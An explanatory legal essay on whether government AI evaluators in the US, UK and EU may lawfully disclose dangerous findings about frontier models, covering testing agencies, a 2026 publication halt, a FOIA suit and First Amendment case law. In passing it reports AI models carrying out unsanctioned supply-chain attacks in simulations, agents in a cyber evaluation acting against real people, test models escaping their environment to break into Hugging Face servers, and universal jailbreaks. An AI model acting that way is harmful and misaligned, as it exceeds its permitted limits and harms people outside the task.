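# Can Government AI Evaluators Lawfully Disclose Dangerous Findings About Frontier Models?

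## What government evaluators find and whom they might tell

Several governments now test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on dangers such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. The evaluators who run the tests may be civil servants, staff on loan from another agency (detailees) or employees of a contractor. Some of what they learn never reaches the public. If an evaluator finds a danger and the agency keeps quiet about it, the country's law determines what the evaluator may disclose and to whom.

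### Who does the testing

The main American testing body has had three names in about three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name had changed by 12 October, when its British counterpart, UK AISI, used the new one in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The change fits President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration’s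 Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* Documents from before that autumn use the older names for the same unit.

CAISSI cannot require anyone to hand over a model. Under its mandate, described on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.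 Evaluators can therefore learn things about a model that no customer could discover by using it. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

Other parts of the government take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI chairs. When it launched in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The person who makes a finding and the manager who decides what to do with it may therefore have different employers, and that can change which law protects the person who made the finding. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory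 belongs to the Energy Department, but a contractor runs it and employs its scientists, who, unlike their colleagues at NIST, are not federal employees.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, belongs to the same group. It also has a role under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models and has the NSA's director determine which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, on terms that include nondisclosure and protection against "insider risk". That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models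 remains hidden* that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this work. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's regular allocation of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and developers work with it voluntarily.

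The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. An evaluator in Brussels may therefore hold information that a company was compelled to provide, while one in Washington or London usually holds information that a company shared voluntarily and could stop sharing.

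### What a dangerous finding looks like

Much of the biological testing measures "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Studies usually compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which researchers asked laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology to put a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a marker peptide, and have its presence confirmed by mass spectrometry. The researchers warned that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run, so an evaluator who disagrees with a result can seldom repeat the experiment before a release date.

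UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an example of an alarming finding. People without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, the step of producing live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), a little over half of the model group would have. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol to produce a virus. But UK AISI also tried selected AI-written protocols in a real laboratory and found them workable, and in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

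UK AISI published this as a trend across models. It did not link the figure to any developer, and it withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A finding about an identifiable, unreleased model is far more sensitive, because it could affect the developer's launch and someone could still act on it.

Evaluators' findings extend beyond biology. UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Other findings concern what models do without being asked. A September 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's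 systems depend on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

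Competent people can also disagree about what a result means. In a laboratory trial that Active Site described in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks. The trial did find signs of modest help with single steps, and its designers had deliberately made the conditions hard. The American guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is only a draft, published on 24 November and open for comment until February 2027. So a manager who closes a file on an alarming result may be hiding it, or may honestly think it weak. The evaluator may not be able to tell which, and this is one reason why protection under whistleblowing laws often depends on whether the person's belief was reasonable, not on whether it later proved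 true.

### Where findings normally go

The agency usually tells the developer what it finds. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI identified security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies then described the improvements they had made, as NIST reported in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). UK AISI's chemical and biological team shares its findings with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The agencies approved these disclosures, so they raise no question of whistleblowing.

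In the United States, these channels can easily lead nowhere. As Transformer pointed out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable only days before the Commerce Department blocked them in 2026, but its tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The public channel has narrowed too, because the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments. In November, ABC News cited two former officials who said that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that someone might alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

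### Three meanings of "lawfully"

Whether an evaluator may "lawfully" disclose a finding depends on three separate questions. Much confusion about whistleblowing comes from answering one of them and assuming the others are settled.

One question is whether the disclosure is a crime. A prosecutor would bring such a case, and the penalty may be prison. The outcome depends mainly on what kind of information the evaluator disclosed, who received it and whether the law allows any defence. Some legal systems have a public-interest defence, under which a court can acquit if the disclosure's public benefit outweighed its harm.

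Another question is whether the employer can fire the evaluator. Whistleblower laws mostly address this question, by making certain reports protected disclosures for which the employer may not punish the person who reported. A security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, is separate from the job. An agency that withdraws it may leave the evaluator formally employed but unable to do the work, and the rules for contesting that decision can differ from the rules for contesting a dismissal.

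A disclosure could also lead to a lawsuit for breach of an agreement, and who can sue whom depends on who signed it. The testing agreement is between the developer and the agency, so a developer that objects to a leak may have a claim against the agency. The evaluator may have signed a separate nondisclosure agreement, and a contractor's employee also has a contract with the contractor. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can also stop providing models without going to court. Managers therefore have a reason to discourage even disclosures that would breach no legal obligation.

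These risks can arise separately. An evaluator may lose their career over a disclosure that no prosecutor could charge, and a law that protects them from dismissal does not by itself protect them from prosecution. A right to disclose also does not always come with a usable remedy. For example, an evaluator unlawfully dismissed for a disclosure might win reinstatement only after several years and considerable hardship.

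### The test case

Suppose an evaluator at CAISSI tests a model a few weeks before its release. The developer has said publicly that the model gives novices little help with a dangerous biological task. The evaluator compares novices using the model with novices using only the internet, and finds that the model helps far more than the developer said. The evaluator sends a written report to the managers, who close the file without giving reasons, and the release goes ahead. The evaluator has good grounds for believing the result and wants to warn someone that it contradicts the developer's statement. The warning would leave out the biological protocol, since publishing the protocol would create the danger the warning is meant to prevent.

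What the evaluator holds could take four forms:

- **(a) Unclassified and free of company secrets.** A short summary of the agency's own result. The developer has already announced the model, and nothing in the summary comes from its confidential files.
- **(b) Containing company secrets.** The same result together with confidential material that the developer gave the government, such as its unpublished test data or the design of its safeguards.
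- **(c) Classified.** The same result after an authorised official has formally marked it as secret for national security.
- **(d) Evidence that the agency altered the finding.** Two drafts of the evaluation report, the earlier with the evaluator's figure and the later with a much lower one that no new data support.

The biological fact is the same in (a), (b) and (c). Which version the evaluator has may depend on where the test took place and what the developer supplied. Other people made those choices before there was any result. Version (d) adds an accusation against the agency. The two drafts could also contain company secrets or a classification marking, but in the plain form of (d) they contain neither.

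The evaluator could take any of these findings to four audiences. The first is inside the government, either a more senior manager or an inspector general, an official in a US agency who investigates complaints with some independence from its head. The second is members of the legislature, and in August 2026 Congress was already asking why the unit's reports had stopped. The third is another regulator, at home or abroad, that has powers over the developer which CAISSI lacks. The fourth is the press and the public, whom the evaluator could also reach by posting under their own name. An agency may routinely share its findings with some of these recipients, as UK AISI does with allied governments, but its staff may still have no right to do so on their own.

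Later sections also cover the same evaluator working in Britain, the European Union, Australia and Canada, and give a conclusion on these versions under each jurisdiction's law.

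## The 2026 halt on publishing US model evaluations

In the test case, managers close the file on one model. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly went much further and told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The text of the instruction is not public, and press accounts differ on its scope. An evaluator needs to know that scope because the law treats a finding that officials merely chose not to publish very differently from one they classified.

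### The order and the instruction

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, called for the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities and the voluntary framework for early access. It directs the agencies to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it makes early access subject to "nondisclosure requirements" among other conditions. The order does not mention biology, chemistry, CAISI or CAISI's reports. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST.

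A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

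On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He did not object to the classified benchmarking and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. His office issued a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), on 30 June. The letter does not independently confirm the halt, since it cites the *Journal*'s article as its source for the instruction.

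### What stopped and what continued

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described a halt on public reports about the capabilities of leading models. In early December, NIST's news page for the unit listed assessments of three Chinese models from after June, new guidance on preparing for incidents, and the draft on measuring uplift. ABC News was therefore too broad when it reported, by November, that the unit "has stopped publishing its research".

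On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published the first of the three assessments, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the third assessment, of GLM-5.3, to 17 September.

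CAISI may have kept publishing evaluations of frontier models from China because President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to, as NIST noted when it released an earlier assessment of DeepSeek. Stopping them would have meant overriding the president's own plan. CAISI can also usually test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer.

NIST's list contains no separate report on an American model since June, and very few from before then. CAISI's model assessments in the year before June were largely of Chinese systems, and the joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI on the list dates from the Biden administration. Most of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May therefore appear to have produced no separate public report, even before the halt.

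Some results for American models still appeared in reports on Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the most cyber-capable American models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards switched off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessment does not name the American models, so six weeks after the reported halt, the public could learn how capable they were as a group but not how each had scored.

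The administration therefore seems to have stopped publishing separate reviews of named American frontier models. The evidence is circumstantial, since a gap in the list of published reports could also mean that no report was ready. The pause may also have been broader at first, as officials could have loosened the instruction in the three weeks between Budd's letter and the release of the GLM-5.2 assessment. Either way, it would cover the test case, which concerns a named American developer's unreleased model.

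### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline but would not describe the result. The official told reporters that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that leading AI companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day and that those present agreed to it. Only companies in the process would get the details, and the order does not require anyone to publish them (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

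Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents anyway. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which may be another reason CAISI could still report on the Chinese ones. During the 30-day review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they would also make it easier for investigators to narrow down who could have leaked information.

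In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops companies or officials from sharing models with foreign governments. An evaluator who wanted to warn UK AISI, and a lawyer advising that evaluator, would need to know the answer.

### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone may request records from a federal agency under this law, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify the refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case about Justice Department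 records. Because requesters cannot see the withheld records, agencies usually have to produce a "Vaughn index", named after a 1973 decision, which describes each record and the reason for withholding it. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

On 7 August the group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) lists the information requested: the framework's text, the terms of participation, the companies taking part, the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal authority for the framework. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group did not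 ask for any model's test results, and it expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It cited the official's August remark as evidence that the framework itself was unclassified.

Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply, and the science office asked for the request in another form. Protect Democracy sued in the federal court in Washington on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month. It argued that developers were releasing frontier models every few weeks or months, so rules disclosed at the usual pace of litigation might already be out of date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September and that Protect Democracy narrowed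 its request to four categories.

On 30 October Cairncross's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said that it could separate no part of them for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
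|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and the government used it because it had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers privileged internal material, including legal advice, deliberations and communications with the president.

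The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely. Someone may have classified the document afterwards, which American rules allow in some circumstances, or only certain passages may be classified. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not show which explanation is correct. If the whole document was already classified on 4 August, the companies would have needed people with security clearances to review it.

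Exemption 5 also looks doubtful for a finished framework. Under *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), an agency may withhold the advice that leads up to a decision, but generally not the final rules it applies. The presidential communications privilege is a separate ground for withholding and could protect more. Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security, so the government may win on Exemption 1 even if its other arguments fail. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims when it published its account on 6 November.

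An agency's right to withhold a record under FOIA does not determine whether an employee may disclose its contents. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. Other laws may still forbid disclosure. Specific criminal statutes cover the disclosure of classified information and company secrets, but usually not of documents that are merely part of an internal discussion. An employee who discloses such a document may still lose their job.

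FOIA would also do little to expose the closed file in the test case. A requester has to describe the records well enough for the agency to find them, and an outsider might not know that the test had taken place. Protect Democracy had lawyers and knew that the document it requested existed, yet it waited twelve weeks for a complete refusal, while the model in the test case would be on the market within a few weeks.

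### Instruction, agreement and classification

A manager's instruction, an agreement with a developer or formal classification can each stop an evaluator from publishing findings. The reported halt on CAISI's reports was an instruction. An agency can discipline staff who defy an instruction, but the instruction does not by itself make disclosure a crime. The Supreme Court considered whether an instruction can take away a whistleblower's protection in Robert MacLean's case. In version (a) of the test case, an unclassified summary with no company secrets, the instruction may be the only barrier to disclosure.

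It has also become harder to tell whose instructions count. Cairncross does not run the Commerce Department, where the evaluators work. The unit's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. ABC News reported that CAISSI's leaders now answer informally to a White House office, which may also give orders. If such an order is oral, an evaluator may later struggle to prove who gave it or what it covered. That could matter a lot in version (d), where the question is who lowered a number between two drafts.

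Agreements with developers kept results private well before June. Under the Biden-era arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST received major new models before and after their release, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The framework's nondisclosure terms are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether they cover only the material that a developer supplies, as in version (b), or also the results of the government's own tests.

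Classification is the most serious of the three for the person disclosing, who could go to prison. The order makes the cyber benchmarking process classified, but the test case concerns biology, and nothing in the order classifies a biological result. An official could still classify one separately, which would turn version (a) into version (c). The marking on the document is a much safer guide than what officials tell reporters. In the dispute over the framework, an evaluator who relied on the official's remark in August would have relied on a status that the government rejected in October. An evaluator would also need to check the marking again just before disclosing.

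### The case for secrecy and the replies

The administration reportedly halted publication because it feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This is a serious reason to keep some details private. A report on which attacks succeeded, and with which prompts, could serve as instructions. An attacker can learn which model to try even from the bare statement that one model is much better at a dangerous task. In the FOIA case, the government claimed that disclosing the framework and the trusted partners' identities could cause "grave damage to national security", but that claim was not about test results.

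The argument is weaker for headline findings. UK AISI already publishes trends while withholding its high-risk tasks, and the Kimi K3 assessment gives the American models' average scores without explaining how to repeat an attack. Naming a model adds some risk, but it also lets customers and lawmakers ask the developer how it has responded to the result. Budd's request for publication "to the extent possible" allows for withholding high-risk tasks and attack instructions.

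Commercial confidentiality is another reason for secrecy. Developers who take part voluntarily could stop sharing unreleased models if an unfavourable report might appear just before a launch. Critics doubt that developers are as free to leave as this suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Protect Democracy's complaint cites the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic on 12 June, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted its controls on 30 June. If developers believe that refusing to cooperate could bring a similar directive, the government can probably publish more than it does without losing access to their models.

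Protect Democracy objects more broadly that nobody can check a secret process. Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, and companies outside the framework cannot tell why they were left out. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said that most staff at the AI companies have no security clearance, so classifying the details would hide them even from many of the people who build the models.

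The group also compared the government's silence with the disclosures that followed an incident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Outside researchers could study both, but had no way to know whether the government was testing for the same failure in its review. The comparison is good but limited, because the break-in had an outside victim and was already public. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by explaining it than a developer has by disclosing a danger that an evaluator finds before release.

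The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, could still publish its findings. In November 2026 it released alarming results from its own tests of AI products. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so Cairncross could not have ordered it to stop. But it cannot freely publish classified information, and testing a product as customers receive it does not show what an unreleased model can do with its safeguards removed. CAISSI's evaluators often have that kind of access, but they work for the executive branch, whose officials decide whether to publish the results.

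## Garcetti v. Ceballos and speech on the job

The officials who decide what CAISI publishes also control its evaluators' jobs. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish its employees for speech, but in Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover what they say as part of their jobs. An evaluator's written report to managers is almost exactly that kind of speech.

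### The prosecutor's memo

In 2000 a defence lawyer asked Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County, to look into an affidavit (a sworn statement) that the police had used to obtain a search warrant. Ceballos concluded that it contained serious misrepresentations, according to FIRE's *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, a free-speech group's summary of the case. For example, the affidavit mentioned tyre tracks on a road surface that he thought would hardly show any. He told his supervisors and wrote a memo recommending that they drop the prosecution, but they went ahead. Ceballos testified for the defence, but the trial judge rejected the challenge to the warrant. Ceballos said the office then punished him by giving him a lesser post, moving him to another courthouse and refusing him a promotion. The office denied retaliating.

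In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against Ceballos by five votes to four, without deciding whether anyone had retaliated against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that employees who speak "pursuant to their official duties" are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not stop their managers from disciplining them for it. Ceballos's memo was unprotected because writing such memos was part of what the county paid him to do, not because it stayed inside the office or concerned his work. Kennedy reasoned that private citizens do nothing comparable, and that an employer needs control over work it has commissioned. He also feared that a different rule would have judges supervising ordinary office communication.

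Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the rule was perverse because it gave employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors. Justice David Souter, joined by Stevens and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have protected speech on the job when it responsibly raised something unusually important, such as official dishonesty or a threat to health and safety. The test case would probably meet that standard. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented on narrower grounds, relying on a prosecutor's professional and constitutional duty to hand over evidence that helps the defence. An AI evaluator has no comparable duty.

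Kennedy answered that an employer who prefers to hear criticism in private can set up internal procedures for it, and that whistleblower and labour laws already protect people who expose wrongdoing. Souter called those laws a patchwork. Congress has since extended the federal whistleblower statute to some speech that is part of an employee's job, so Kennedy's answer is stronger for federal staff than it was in 2006. But Stevens's objection is stronger for dangerous AI findings than it was for Ceballos. Only a newspaper article has a chance of First Amendment protection, but it has to leave out the biological details that let someone check the result, which a report to managers can safely include.

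### How the test works

Under Garcetti, a court first asks whether the employee was speaking as part of the job. If so, the constitutional claim fails. Judges look at what the employee actually does, since Kennedy warned that employers cannot take away employees' rights by writing very broad job descriptions.

If the employee spoke as a citizen, the court asks whether the speech addressed a matter of public concern. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), a New Orleans prosecutor who was unhappy about a transfer gave her colleagues a questionnaire about office morale and management. The Supreme Court looked at its content, form and context, and treated nearly all of it as a personal grievance. Only a question about pressure to work on political campaigns touched on a matter of public concern, and it was not enough to outweigh her boss's reasonable fear of disruption.

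The court then weighs the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running an efficient service. This balance comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which arose after an Illinois school board fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about its spending. The teacher won, even though parts of the letter were wrong, because he had not made the errors knowingly or recklessly and the letter had not disrupted the school. Judges also consider whether the speech damaged close working relationships or broke a confidence. An employee who wins on the balance must still show that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the employer can avoid liability by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech.

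In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court clarified Garcetti's first question, whether an employee spoke as a citizen. Edward Lane ran a youth programme at an Alabama community college and discovered that a state legislator on its payroll was doing no work. He fired her, testified against her under subpoena, and later lost his job. All nine justices held that he had testified as a citizen, because giving such testimony was not ordinarily part of his duties. It did not matter that he had learned the facts at work. Lane still could not collect damages from the college president who dismissed him, because the law had been unclear at the time. Three justices added that the ruling left open whether people who testify as part of their job, such as laboratory analysts, also speak as citizens.

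Courts apply a stricter version of the balance to rules that restrict speech in advance. *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (NTEU, 1995) concerned a law that barred federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The Court held that because such a rule affects many employees and everyone who might want to hear them, the government must show that the harms it fears are real and outweigh all of the lost speech. The Court found that the government had not shown this for the lower- and middle-ranking employees who sued.

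### The evaluator's choices

The internal report in the test case is official speech under Garcetti, whichever version of the finding it contains. If the managers demote the evaluator for it, the First Amendment offers no protection. A complaint to someone outside the normal chain of command might count as citizen speech if making it was not part of the evaluator's actual duties.

A conference talk could count as either job speech or citizen speech. If CAISSI sends the evaluator to present its work, the talk is part of the job. If the evaluator speaks during a holiday, without the agency's slides or name, there is a good argument that they are speaking as a citizen.

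An opinion article written at home probably gives the evaluator the best constitutional claim. Under *Lane*, the article can draw on knowledge gained at work, and the danger of an AI model is clearly a matter of public concern. How a court would weigh the evaluator's interests against the agency's is much harder to predict. With version (a), the unclassified summary, the evaluator could point to the public's interest in safety and to the omission of the protocol. CAISSI would reply that developers will stop lending it models if they cannot trust its staff. Courts give weight to an employer's reasonable predictions of harm, so the evaluator could lose even with version (a). Company secrets in version (b) or a classification marking in version (c) would make the agency's case far stronger. Version (d) would help the evaluator because the public has a strong interest in learning that officials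 altered a safety result.

Sworn testimony to Congress under subpoena resembles Lane's testimony in court, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the same rule covers congressional hearings. An evaluator sent as the agency's own witness would be speaking as part of the job. An informal conversation with a senator's staff would lack the oath and subpoena that counted in Lane's favour. The Lloyd–La Follette Act separately bars interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress, but it provides no remedy of its own.

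An evaluator who has left the government has no job there to lose, so Garcetti matters little. Nondisclosure agreements and criminal laws still apply, and former staff with security clearances may have to submit their writings for review. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not help employees of private contractors, such as the scientists at Los Alamos, if their employer fires them on its own initiative.

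### Scholarship and government science

Souter worried that Garcetti would let public universities punish professors for their research and teaching, which are also official duties. The majority distinguished most job-related speech from speech that might affect academic freedom (Education Week, 2006), and it declined to decide whether its rule covers scholarship and teaching. Several federal appeals courts have since held that it does not. One of them, in *Demers v. Austin* (2014), applied the Pickering balance to a Washington State University professor's plan for reorganising his department.

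A government scientist could argue that the same reasoning covers research at NIST. Its staff publish peer-reviewed papers, and their findings are useful only if reported honestly. But the exception rests largely on the independence that universities traditionally give professors. A CAISI evaluator usually tests models that the agency has chosen, and the report belongs to the agency. The argument is more plausible for a methods paper that the evaluator designed and wrote as research than for an assessment of a named model, but relying on it would be risky in either case.

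### The Commerce Department's rules

Since CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, its staff have some permission to speak that does not depend on the Constitution. The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), an internal order, divides their public statements into three main kinds:

| Kind of statement | What it covers | What the employee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Official work on research results of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish | Get the unit head's approval for written and audiovisual material |
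| Other official communication | Statements about department business made on a superior's orders, or largely in working hours or with government resources | Get approval, including from public affairs staff if it is for the media |
| Private communication on a work-related subject | Statements prepared on the employee's own time and without government resources | Give notice and submit material for a review of at most 14 days |

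The rules for research look generous. Managers may not refuse approval because of a result's policy implications, and public affairs staff may help with presentation but may not change the substance. Researchers can appeal a refusal to a senior career employee. They may also tell journalists their own scientific conclusions, with a disclaimer if necessary. The Department of Commerce told scientists in an accompanying question-and-answer sheet that they did not have to work with public affairs staff on such communications.

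The exceptions could remove much of this freedom for an evaluator. Research that contains proprietary or classified information does not qualify, which excludes versions (b) and (c). Statements that discuss policy or management do not qualify either, and version (d) is an accusation about management. Even for version (a), managers could argue that CAISSI does not "ordinarily" publish results on American models, since it has rarely done so. PEER (2010), a group that defends public employees in environmental work, criticised the research category in a petition as a limited "carve-out". It contrasted the order with an earlier policy at the department's weather and ocean agency, which had asked scientists only to make clear when they were giving personal views.

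The private route may be better for an opinion article. Reviewers are allowed to check only for restricted material, ethics violations and views wrongly attributed to the department, so they cannot validly object that the article is embarrassing. The fourteen-day review could also fit into the few weeks before the model's release. But the order does not authorise disclosure of anything that a department or unit policy restricts, and the reported instruction of June 2026 might count as such a policy. The managers would also learn from the submission what the evaluator intends to publish.

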